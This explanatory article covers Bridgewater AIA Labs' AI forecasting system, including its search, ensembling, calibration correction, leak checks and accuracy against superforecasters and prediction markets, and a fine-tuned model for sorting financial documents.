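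The other forecasts for this question aren't public, so the numbers in the following steps are made up. Suppose the ten forecasts average 62%, and some agents used a base rate of 61% while others used 70%. A supervisor agent reads all ten pieces of reasoning, finds this disagreement and searches for the correct figure. It then writes its own forecast and rates its confidence in the revision as high, medium or low. If the rating is high, the revised forecast replaces the average. Otherwise the system keeps 62%. Finally, a formula moves the probability away from 50%, in this case from 62% to 70%. The index rose, so the formula would have improved the score on this question from 0.14 to 0.09.

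AIA Labs chose o3 partly as a precaution. In a test without the supervisor, on prediction-market questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored better than o3 (0.1195 against 0.1242, where lower is better). But Sonnet 4's training data ran close to the dates of the questions, so it may have known some of the answers. OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did worse than both, at 0.1412.

The ForecastBench scores for successive versions of the system were:

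| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| One forecast with agentic search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts with agentic search | 0.1140 |
| Ten forecasts and the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with the correction | 0.1076 |

The total improvement is an eighth of the starting score. A forecaster who gave every event a probability of either 14% or 86%, and was right about those probabilities, would score about the same as the version without search. The forecaster would need to be right with probabilities of 12% and 88% to match the full system. Alur and colleagues report significance tests for the full system but not for its parts, so the smallest improvements may be partly due to chance.

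### What search adds

Earlier forecasting systems usually searched in a fixed way. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that retrieved news, generated forecasts and combined them. In AIA Labs' version of fixed search, the model writes three queries and must forecast from the results. Agentic search lets the model choose new searches based on what it has read. If an article on bonds mentions a coming Federal Reserve meeting, for example, the model can look up the date.

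Alur and colleagues tried both methods with two commercial search services, called A and B. Agentic search improved the score by about 0.0034 with either service, from 0.1174 to 0.1140 with A and from 0.1217 to 0.1182 with B. Switching from B to A improved it slightly more, by about 0.0042. The researchers suspect that the web pages B returned contained little relevant information, whereas A returned a direct answer to the question. The best version could also search Bridgewater's own collection of news, so its better score may not be due entirely to the search service.

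Fixed search with service B was barely better than no search. This may explain why Karger and colleagues found that search did not help language models forecast.

The benefit of search also depends on the questions and on the age of the model's knowledge. On the 76 questions from prediction markets, search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085 when the model had no access to market prices, a much larger gain than on the whole benchmark. News is probably more useful for forecasting an election than for forecasting whether a share price will be higher in a month. In August 2025, more than a year after o3's knowledge ended, Alur and colleagues ran the system on live markets, 64 of which closed within days. It scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time.

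### Why ten forecasts beat one

Two runs of the same model on the same question can give quite different answers, because language models choose words partly at random and one early search leads to another. Averaging helps for a reason that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, take from the classical theory of combining predictions. With squared errors, the error of an average equals the average error of its members minus a term for how much they differ:

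(p̄ − o)² = mean of (pᵢ − o)² − mean of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here o is the outcome, pᵢ is each forecast and p̄ is their average. If three forecasts are 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.117. The averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference, about 0.027, equals the variance of the three forecasts.

Averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of the random variance between them, so the improvement from 0.1182 to 0.1140 implies that a typical run differed by about seven percentage points from the average for its question. By the same calculation, five runs would capture almost nine tenths of the gain from ten, and a hundred would improve the score by less than 0.0005 more. Alur and colleagues saw a similar pattern on their larger set of prediction-market questions, where the score improved sharply between one and five runs and only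 modestly after that. Taking the median of ten forecasts, or dropping the highest and lowest before averaging, made almost no difference to the score.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that most of the runs share. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives an example from his own forecasting system. After President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the Gulf of America, a question asked whether the geography website WorldAtlas would show the new name before July 2025. Five runs gave an average probability of 57%. Only one took into account that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw, and its final forecast was 28%. The site didn't make the change in time, so the average scored much worse than that one run.

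Using different models is one way to make forecasting errors less alike. The best combination of five forecasts that Aitchison and colleagues found came from four different models, while the AIA Forecaster used ten runs of a single model.

### A supervisor that can search

A more ambitious way to combine forecasts is to have a language model read them all and judge the arguments. Alur and colleagues tried this with the method of Halawi and colleagues and got 0.1168, clearly worse than the 0.1140 from simple averaging. Telling the model to pick the best of the ten forecasts gave 0.1191. That is hardly better than a forecast chosen at random, which scored 0.1199 in this test. (The random choice scored 0.1182 in the test of averaging, presumably because it picked different forecasts.)

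Alur and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. Suppose nine runs forecast 30% and one forecasts 80%, with a dramatic argument. The average is 35%. A model that gives that argument heavy weight might answer 55%, and if the event doesn't happen, its score is 0.30 instead of 0.12. The outlier is sometimes right, as with WorldAtlas, but the model has no new information for identifying those cases. Its answer also comes from a single run, so it probably brings back some of the randomness that averaging had removed.

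Experiments with groups of models support the same conclusion. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, a 2025 experiment, three models forecast separately, read one another's reasoning and then revised their answers. Some groups had three copies of one model, and others had one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that deliberation improves accuracy in mixed groups but not in groups made up of copies of one model, which would include a group of ten copies of o3.

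The AIA supervisor's advantage is that it can add new information. It identifies the facts on which the runs disagree, often a base rate or a doubtful claim, and searches for them. This version scored 0.1125. In 3.8% of cases, its forecast was more accurate than all ten original forecasts. Those cases must come from the supervisor's revisions, because an average always lies between the highest and lowest forecasts and so can never be more accurate than all of them.

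Keeping only high-confidence revisions protects the system from a bad supervisor. The average is already good, so one agent's opinion should replace it only when the search finds something decisive, such as an official figure that settles the dispute. Otherwise, the revision is just another opinion about the same evidence.

This rule also makes it hard to tell how much the extra search contributed. The supervisor without search always replaced the average, while the one with search did so only when it was highly confident. Part of the gap between 0.1168 and 0.1125 may therefore come from keeping the average for most forecasts. A fairer test would have applied the same confidence rule to both supervisors.

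Later evidence on the supervisor is mixed. Zhang and Stadie (2026) rebuilt the system for *One Fabrication Is Enough*, and their supervisor reached high confidence in fewer than a tenth of runs, so the doubts it recorded mostly had no effect. Murphy tried a similar supervisor in preliminary tests on ForecastBench and found that it did worse than the simple average, though he gives no figures. The original gain over the average was only 0.0015, so a small change in the model or the questions could erase it.

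### Training a model to weigh the reasoning

A year later, AIA Labs started from a different weakness, which is that a system that answers every question separately can contradict itself. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. This is impossible, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. Changing both numbers to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it also makes the correct forecast wrong.

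Yuan and colleagues' solution is to give a model the reasoning behind the forecasts. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, such as questions about the opposite event or a broader version of the same event. GPT-5.1 searches the web and makes a forecast for each one. A smaller open-weight model from the Qwen family then reads the whole group, about seven questions on average, and revises the forecasts. They fine-tuned this model to achieve a low Brier score, few contradictions and small changes to the original forecasts, giving the three aims roughly equal weight.

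On 1,587 ForecastBench questions from mid-2026, the trained model improved the score by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375, and cut the measures of contradiction by 82% to 90%. Averaging ten ordinary runs improved the score by 6.6%. GPT-5.1, doing the same reading without special training, improved it by 5.8%, so an untrained reader again did not beat the average. The trained model's lead over averaging could be due to chance (p = 0.21), but its forecasts contradicted one another far less.

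Yuan and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the reasoning, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Without the penalty for contradictions, it was 9.7%, so the penalty didn't make the forecasts more accurate, though consistency helps people who have to act on them. A model trained to read ten runs of the same question, with no related questions and no new searches, still improved the score by 8.9%. This qualifies the lesson of 2025, because reading other forecasts seems to work without further search if training on real outcomes has taught the model which reasoning deserves weight.

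### Why language models hedge

The AIA Forecaster's last step corrects for excessive caution. Alur and colleagues found that o3 tended to give probabilities too close to 50%, for example 60% when the true probability was more like 85%. They think the likely cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters may well prefer a cautious answer to a bold one that could turn out wrong. Prompting the model to be less cautious made little difference.

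One of their examples is convincing. The model had to forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. It calculated that the record had more than a 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast to 97% to "hedge" against unknowns. Their other example, the bond forecast of 60%, is much weaker. The base rate was 61%, so the forecast was reasonable, and the fact that the index rose doesn't show otherwise. Establishing hedging requires checking, across many forecasts, whether events given a 60% chance happen clearly more than 60% of the time.

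Averaging can add to the problem. If the right answer is 97%, a run can be too high by at most three points but too low by much more, so errors tend to pull the average towards 50%. The runs may also have found different evidence for the same conclusion. Two forecasts of 70% based on separate evidence can together justify a forecast above 70%, but their average is still 70%.

### The correction and the square root of three

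The correction, a simple form of Platt scaling, works on odds. A probability of 0.70 means odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33 to 1. The system takes the natural logarithm of the odds, multiplies it by √3, which is about 1.73, and converts the result back into a probability:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

A forecast of 70% has log odds of 0.847. Multiplying these by √3 gives 1.468, which corresponds to odds of about 4.34 to 1, or a probability of 81%. The same calculation turns a forecast of 30% into 19% and leaves 50% unchanged.

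The change helps only if the original forecasts were too cautious. The forecast closer to the true probability has the better expected Brier score, so moving from 0.70 to 0.81 helps only if events that the system rates at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The expected score improves from 0.150 to 0.129 if they happen 85% of the time, but worsens from 0.210 to 0.223 if they happen 70% of the time. The change also tends to worsen forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, such as Murphy's 57% for WorldAtlas, which would have become 62%.

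On ForecastBench, the correction was the second most useful part of the system, after search. Its exact contribution is unclear. Alur and colleagues compare a corrected score of 0.1076 with 0.1140 for the plain average, but 0.1076 is also the score of the full system, which includes the supervisor. If the corrected score includes the supervisor, the correction improved the score by about 0.0049. If it doesn't, the correction improved the score by 0.0064 and the supervisor didn't improve it further.

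They fixed the multiplier in advance to avoid tailoring it to the benchmark. A multiplier fitted to ForecastBench scored only slightly better, at 0.1071, while one fitted to Halawi and colleagues' questions scored 0.1104. The right amount of correction therefore depends on the questions.

The number √3 comes from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), which studies how to combine forecasts from experts whose information partly overlaps and does not concern cautious language models. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that their method moves the average away from the prior, the probability one would give before hearing from any expert. The AIA Forecaster instead moves it away from 50%. Suppose an event had a 10% chance before any news and the ten forecasts now average 20%. The news has raised the estimate, so moving the average √3 times as far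 from the prior gives 27%. The AIA formula gives 8%, which is lower than the chance before the news. The theory therefore gives little support for this use of √3, and the case for it depends on the test results.

Those results have not carried over well to newer models. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same formula to GPT-5.1's forecasts, it worsened the score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They seem to have applied it to single runs, which are often more extreme than averages and so need it less. Murphy found no clear gain from Platt scaling with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that all the models it tested were overconfident on yes-or-no questions about science, in which case the formula would make their forecasts worse.

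Fitting the correction to each model's own record works better. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), fitted Platt scaling improved Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.129. A fitted multiplier can also be smaller than 1, which pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50%.

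## How accurate the AIA Forecaster is

Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster mostly on past events. They tried to hide later news from it and compared its forecasts with those people and markets made at the time. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it had a Brier score of 0.1076, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.1110, and the best earlier AI system on the benchmark scored 0.133. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market price.

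| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | General public | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 498 from ForecastBench | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | 0.1451 | – |
| 602 from an updated ForecastBench | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | 0.1510 | – |
| The 76 of the 498 that came from prediction markets | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.1035 | 0.0965 |
| 1,610 from liquid prediction markets | 0.1258 | – | – | 0.1106 |

The larger set of 602 questions presumably reuses the superforecaster forecasts from the smaller set, with more of the outcomes known, so it is probably not an independent second test. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters made forecasts for the benchmark only once, on July 21, 2024.

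### The comparison with superforecasters

The difference between 0.1076 and 0.1110 has a p-value of 0.15. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would give the system a lead at least this large about 15% of the time. Alur and colleagues correctly call the system "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, but a test can miss a real difference if it has too few questions, as a test with ten questions almost always would.

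To show that two forecasters are equally good, researchers would have to choose a difference too small to matter and show that the true difference is smaller. The published p-value allows a rough check. It implies a standard error of about 0.0033 if the test was one-sided, which is the assumption that best fits the other published p-values. The true difference could then plausibly be anywhere from a superforecaster lead of 0.003 to a system lead of 0.010. For comparison, averaging ten runs instead of using one improved the system's score by 0.004. The two may therefore be equally accurate, but either could be better by enough to matter.

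The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the p-value does not account for the randomness in the language model's answers and many of the 498 questions are closely related. ForecastBench can score one question from a database, such as whether a share price will rise, at up to eight dates.

The benchmark's human forecast for each question was the median answer from a small panel of superforecasters, eight on average and sometimes only three. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, objects that the panellists worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the objection is reasonable.

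Alur and colleagues gave the superforecasters another advantage. The system's last step moves its forecasts away from 50%, and they applied the same correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, using the multiplier that improved those forecasts most. The system still had the better score.

The AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters comes entirely from the 422 database questions, where the published scores imply about 0.113 for the system and 0.118 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters were slightly ahead on the 76 questions from prediction markets. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, gives a likely reason. Looking up a lot of data and working out base rates helps on database questions, and language models are well suited to that work. Questions from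 prediction markets more often need judgment about one-off events.

### What the market price contributed

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as a dollar, if an event happens. A price of 36 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a chance of about 36%. The system scored 0.075 on the 76 market questions when it received the market price along with each question, and 0.085 without the price. The price alone scored about 0.096, so the system improved on it considerably. A language model that had the price but no search scored 0.103, which is worse than the price alone.

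The superforecasters had the price too. Dominus found it attached to every market question in the human survey, and one forecaster wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the system can match experts on questions for which no market exists, including most of the questions that a macro investor asks. (The effect on the headline score is small because market questions make up only 15% of the benchmark. Without prices, the system would have scored about 0.109 on the full set.)

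At least 19 of these 76 questions also seem to have been scored without a final outcome. Alur and colleagues write that every event was settled by June 2025, but some of the questions have deadlines as late as 2050. According to Dominus, only 57 market questions from that round had been resolved by August 2026. The unresolved questions were most likely scored against a later market price. If so, the system was partly predicting a price after seeing an earlier one, which is easier than predicting the event.

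### Against liquid markets

Alur and colleagues consider ForecastBench relatively easy and think parts of it, such as chess ratings, are irrelevant to policy and economics. They therefore built a second benchmark from 322 markets that closed between April 2 and May 23, 2025. They kept markets on politics, economics, finance and technology, and excluded sports, weather, and short-lived and thinly traded markets. They asked each market's question as of five dates, the last usually a day before the outcome, for a total of 1,610 questions.

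The market scored 0.1106 and the system 0.1258. The p-value for the difference is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so on a strict reading the system is also "statistically indistinguishable" from the market. Alur and colleagues still say that it trails the market, which is sensible. Saying that it has matched superforecasters would call for the same caution.

Market prices are public, so an investor can combine them with the AIA Forecaster's predictions. Alur and colleagues found that the best-scoring mixture gave the system a weight of 0.33 and the market price a weight of 0.67. It scored 0.106, better than either alone.

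A less accurate forecaster can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them 90% and 50%, for an average score of 0.13. The system gave them 50% and 80%, for a worse average of 0.145. A blend with one third of the weight on the system gives about 77% and 60%, and its average score is 0.107. The formula for averaging forecasts also works with unequal weights:

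blend = wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

where A is the system's score, M is the market's, w is the weight on the system and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts. Giving the system a little weight improves on the market whenever D is larger than A − M. Here A − M is 0.015, and the published scores imply that D is about 0.044. The system and the market typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points, so the system was not just copying the price.

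The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47. The interval excludes zero, which is decent evidence that the system's forecasts contained information missing from the market price. That matters more to a hedge fund than the comparison with superforecasters. It doesn't show that anyone could have made money, because the improvement from 0.111 to 0.106 doesn't account for trading costs, and a fund can place only small bets in most prediction markets without moving the price.

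On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the best mixture of the system's forecast and the market price gave the system a weight of 0.87, and blending made its score slightly worse. Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price added nothing on these questions. This is not surprising, since the system had already seen the price.

### Foreknowledge bias

All these results depend on the system having no access to information from after the forecast date. Its language model, o3, was trained on data that ended before the events in question, so the main risk was search. If a search returns an article from after the forecast date, the system can appear skilful when it has only found the answer. Alur and colleagues call this foreknowledge bias.

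In their clearest example, they asked a search service about shares in Tapestry, an American fashion company, and told it to use nothing from after July 21, 2024. The answer included the price on July 23, 2025, about $108.72, and the inference that the price in July 2024 was "likely lower". The service had read a web page as it stood a year later, and the page contained a widget that always displays the latest price. The answer would have given a very strong hint to a model forecasting whether the shares would rise after July 2024.

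Pages that people keep editing cause the same problem. A search for the chess player Arjun Erigaisi with the same cutoff date returned Wikipedia's current article, which reported that his rating had passed 2800 in December 2024. The researchers blocked some of the worst pages, including weather records, share-price histories and biographies of chess players.

To measure the remaining leaks, Alur and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious search results, then checked 502 results by hand. They found leaks in 16 of the 81 results the model had flagged and in 9 of the 421 it had passed. From these figures, they estimate that about 1.65% of all search results contained leaks.

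The true leak rate is probably higher than the researchers estimate. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the full set of 4,411, so the sample makes the model look better at catching leaks than it was. Of the 421 sampled results that the model did not flag, 9 (2.1%) were leaks. At that rate, it missed about 89 leaks among the 4,175 unflagged results in the full set, compared with the researchers' estimate of 26. Adding the roughly 47 leaks it caught gives a leak rate of about 3.1%. This estimate rests on only nine missed leaks, so anything from 2% to 5% is plausible.

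Even so, leaks probably don't explain the main result. In a simpler version of the system that scored 0.1159, removing every flagged response changed the score only to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags changed it to 0.1166. Neither check accounts for leaks the model missed. But if those helped about as much as the ones it caught, removing them would worsen the score by perhaps another 0.0004, which is small compared with the system's 0.0034 lead over the superforecasters.

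Leaked information can badly distort such a test, as happened when the researchers tried a different language model, OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120b. The system then scored 0.1076 on the liquid-market questions, better than with any other model and better than the market. This matches the system's headline score on ForecastBench only by coincidence. The researchers found that 17% of the model's news searches had returned leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions. Alur and colleagues call the model's performance "a mirage". From the score alone, they might have concluded that a free model could beat prediction markets.

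### The live test

The surest way to keep a forecasting system from seeing the answers is to test it on events that haven't happened yet. In a live test in August 2025, the researchers ran the system on 250 open prediction markets every night for a week, without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, the system scored 0.1002, compared with 0.1111 for the market price.

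This result is encouraging, but 64 markets are far too few to show whether the system or the market is more accurate, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across questions, its average over 64 questions has a standard error of 0.025, more than twice the observed gap. A convincing result would need more than a thousand independent markets. These 64 also closed unusually soon, within days, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made months ahead.

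For the 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, the researchers could only measure how far each forecast was from the market price. The average squared difference was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without. They treat closeness to the price as a sign of skill, which is reasonable for a system that can't see the price. But this measure can't show that the system is better than the market, because forecasts that matched the price exactly would get the best possible score, zero.

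### Outside criticism

Bridgewater claims on its website that the AIA Forecaster was the first publicly described AI system to "verifiably match" expert forecasters on a large number of questions. Further down the same page, it makes the more modest claim that the system's performance was "comparable" to that of superforecasters "at the time of launch".

"Verifiably" is the hardest word to defend. Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly, because the report doesn't name the two search services and the best version also searched Bridgewater's own collection of news. There also seems to be no public record of an outside organisation testing the system. It is not among the leading systems that the Forecasting Research Institute named in July 2026, nor in the top rankings that Metaculus, a forecasting website, published for its spring 2026 tournament. (Some ForecastBench entries are anonymous,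 so Bridgewater could have entered without saying so.)

The most direct published criticism is in *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses and about 80 other works. It considers all claims that AI had matched superforecasters unproven because they relied on past questions, and it asks for live tournaments instead. It criticizes the AIA Forecaster report for the leaks and the small number of live markets, but says that it "has done the best job" of all the reports making such claims.

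In late 2025 the AIA Forecaster was probably about as accurate as the median of a small panel of superforecasters, on a benchmark made up mostly of database questions. This was still a notable result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published a month before the AIA report, placed the best model on the institute's leaderboard behind superforecasters, with scores of 0.101 and 0.081 respectively. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. These scores adjust for the difficulty of the questions, so they aren't comparable with the AIA Forecaster's.

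### Forecasting in late 2026

AI caught up roughly on that schedule. In April 2026 superforecasters were still clearly ahead on ForecastBench's market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the best AI system's error there about 50% higher than theirs. By July, entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and Cassi's system and an anonymous entry were the only ones to have ranked above them on market questions. Like AIA Labs' system, Cassi's searches for news, makes several forecasts and has a language model analyse the reasoning behind them, though Cassi combines different models.

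These systems forecast events whose outcomes nobody knew, which rules out foreknowledge. But the comparison with people is weaker than the AIA Forecaster's. The superforecasters' answers still date from July 2024, and the newest systems have answered none of the same questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains. So the institute has to estimate how hard each set of questions was. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

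There is also a dispute over how much of the AI systems' success comes from the market price. ForecastBench scores forecasts on an index where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. On market questions, its simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

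A Financial Times test, summarised by Good Judgment, is closer to Bridgewater's business. It compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, largely because it relied on market forecasts. An investor gains nothing from a forecaster that repeats the market price, even when that price is accurate. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates.

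Metaculus runs the cleanest current comparison between AI and people. It gives its best human forecasters, the Pros, the same new questions as the AI systems and hides the Pros' answers. It then scores the median of ten leading systems against a team of ten Pros, where zero means they did equally well. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The last two gaps could easily be chance. Individually, people still had an edge in the summer, when four of the ten Pros beat every AI system, down from nine in the spring.

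AI systems also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, where they held five of the top ten places in August 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI and human forecasters are equal. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, however, Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

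If he is right, a forecaster as good as the one AIA Labs described in 2025 is no longer much of an advantage, because rival funds can buy one from companies such as Mantic, FutureSearch or Preseen. A fund could still gain an advantage on conditional questions, such as what would happen to share prices if a particular party won an election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

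## A model trained to judge financial documents

In June 2026 AIA Labs published a study of a model trained on the opinions of Bridgewater's investors to sort financial documents. Rival funds can't buy those opinions, though they can rent the same language models and buy the same forecasts. AIA Labs worked on the study with Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The model matched the investors' own answers 84.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best frontier model in the test, and each task cost 13.8 times less to run.

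Bridgewater presents the result as an early case of "differentiated intelligence", meaning models that an organisation tunes to its own needs.

### Six filtering tasks

The study is about triage, the work of deciding which of the day's articles, reports and emails deserve an investor's time. Three of the six tasks call for a judgment of relevance:

- whether a financial article matters to a senior investment professional
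- whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading
- whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question

The other three tasks involve boilerplate, the standard text that recurs from one issue to the next. In two of them, the model finds where the boilerplate begins, first in a document and then in an email. In the last, it determines whether a research document contains only recurring material or also one-off analysis, and finds the last page of that analysis.

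Bridgewater illustrates the first task with two Financial Times headlines, one about President Trump insisting that Greenland was his and the other about American shares falling sharply after he threatened new tariffs on China. Both stories mix geopolitics with finance, but the investors marked only the tariff story as relevant to American markets, because they thought few people would take the Greenland story seriously. The difference is hard to put into a rule, because one such as "ignore territorial threats" would fail badly if an army gathered at a border.

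For the relevance tasks, the unit also calculated an F1 score, because accuracy alone can flatter a useless filter. If 100 of 1,000 articles are relevant, a filter that rejects everything is 90% accurate and finds nothing. A filter that selects 120 articles, 80 of them relevant, is 94% accurate, which looks only slightly better. F1 combines precision P, the share of selected articles that are relevant, with recall R, the share of relevant articles that the filter finds:

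F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The filter that rejects everything scores 0. The other one has a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, so it scores 0.73.

### How far written instructions went

The unit first gave each frontier model a prompt that only stated the task, and the models averaged close to 50%. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and reframed some of the questions. A small company's initial public offering, for instance, is financial news but too minor to interest a macro investor. The models did better when they could sort articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant.

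| Model (2026 release) | Simple prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | 45.6% | 78.0% |

Software that automatically searches for better prompts did not improve the results further. All five models stayed below 80%, the level Bridgewater says its investors expect before they trust a system in their daily work.

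Bridgewater likens the scores in the middle column to a coin flip, which understates how well the models did. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the questions that ask for an exact place in a text, so it would average closer to 25%.

The trained model is wrong on 15.3% of documents and GPT-5.5 on 21.8%, and this gives the study's other headline number:

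(21.8 − 15.3) / 21.8 = 29.8% fewer errors

For every 1,000 documents, that means 65 fewer mistakes, though the trained model still makes 153.

These figures also allow a rough test of Bridgewater's claim that the judgments that matter most are often the hardest to put into words. GPT-5.5 with a simple prompt scored about 36 points below the trained model. Written instructions closed about 30 points of that gap, so the experts could explain most of what the models had been missing. The tacit part of their judgment accounts for at most the remaining 6.5 points. Those points took the models past the 80% line, so they may still be worth paying for.

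### Cleaning the labels

AIA Labs needed thousands of examples of judgment to train a model. Because investors' time is expensive, it first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly. When the researchers read the models' written reasoning, they realised that the labels were often wrong, a problem that also came up in the unit's work on database queries.

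They then found a way to use the experts sparingly:

1. Train a model on the cheap labels.
2. Ask the trained model to label the same documents again.
3. Pick out the documents where its answer differs from the label it was trained on.
4. Send only those documents to Bridgewater's experts, and correct the labels that they reject.

A model's answer can differ from a label in its own training data because training mostly picks up patterns that fit many examples, and a careless label often contradicts those patterns. A mismatch therefore means that the document is hard or the label is wrong, and either is a good reason to ask an expert.

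In a made-up example, the vendors label 1,000 articles and get 150 wrong. The model disagrees with 180 of the labels, including 110 of the wrong ones. The experts read those 180 articles instead of all 1,000, and correcting the 110 errors reduces the share of wrong labels from 15% to 4%.

The scheme is much better at catching careless mistakes than consistent ones. If the vendors marked every story about Trump as relevant, the model would learn to do the same. Its label for the Greenland article would then match theirs, and no expert would review it. Training for too long would also make the scheme ineffective, because a model that has memorised every label produces no disagreements to review. The researchers used the procedure only on the training data and measured the final accuracy on separate documents.

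### GRPO and the training platform

AIA Labs started from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight, 235-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before AIA Labs trained it, the model scored 44.8% on the six tasks. The unit used Tinker, a commercial training service from Thinking Machines Lab that became generally available in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains that customers control the training algorithm while Tinker schedules the work across many processors and recovers when one crashes. A small team can therefore try several training methods without running its own cluster.

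The first method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RLVR from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each attempt's reward r (1 or 0) with the group's average, then divides by the standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage A:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose the model labels the Greenland article four times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. If three of the four attempts had been right, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that article.

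An older method, PPO, uses a second model, typically about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory and computation the second model would need. Training with GRPO raised Qwen's accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%, still below what a frontier model achieved with a good prompt.

### Three changes to the recipe

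The largest improvement came from the order of the training data. The researchers tried teaching the tasks one after another, mixing all six in every batch, and giving each batch to a single task in rotation. Rotation worked best, beating full mixing by 12.1 points. Bridgewater doesn't explain why. A task with long answers may dominate the update from a mixed batch because it contributes more words, whereas rotation gives every task its own updates.

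Another 10.1 points came from the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into changes to the model. Training often updates the model several times from one batch of attempts, and after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that wrote them. The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each word's effect by the word's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. A word whose probability has risen from 1% to 6% counts six times as much, and a few such words can distort the whole update.

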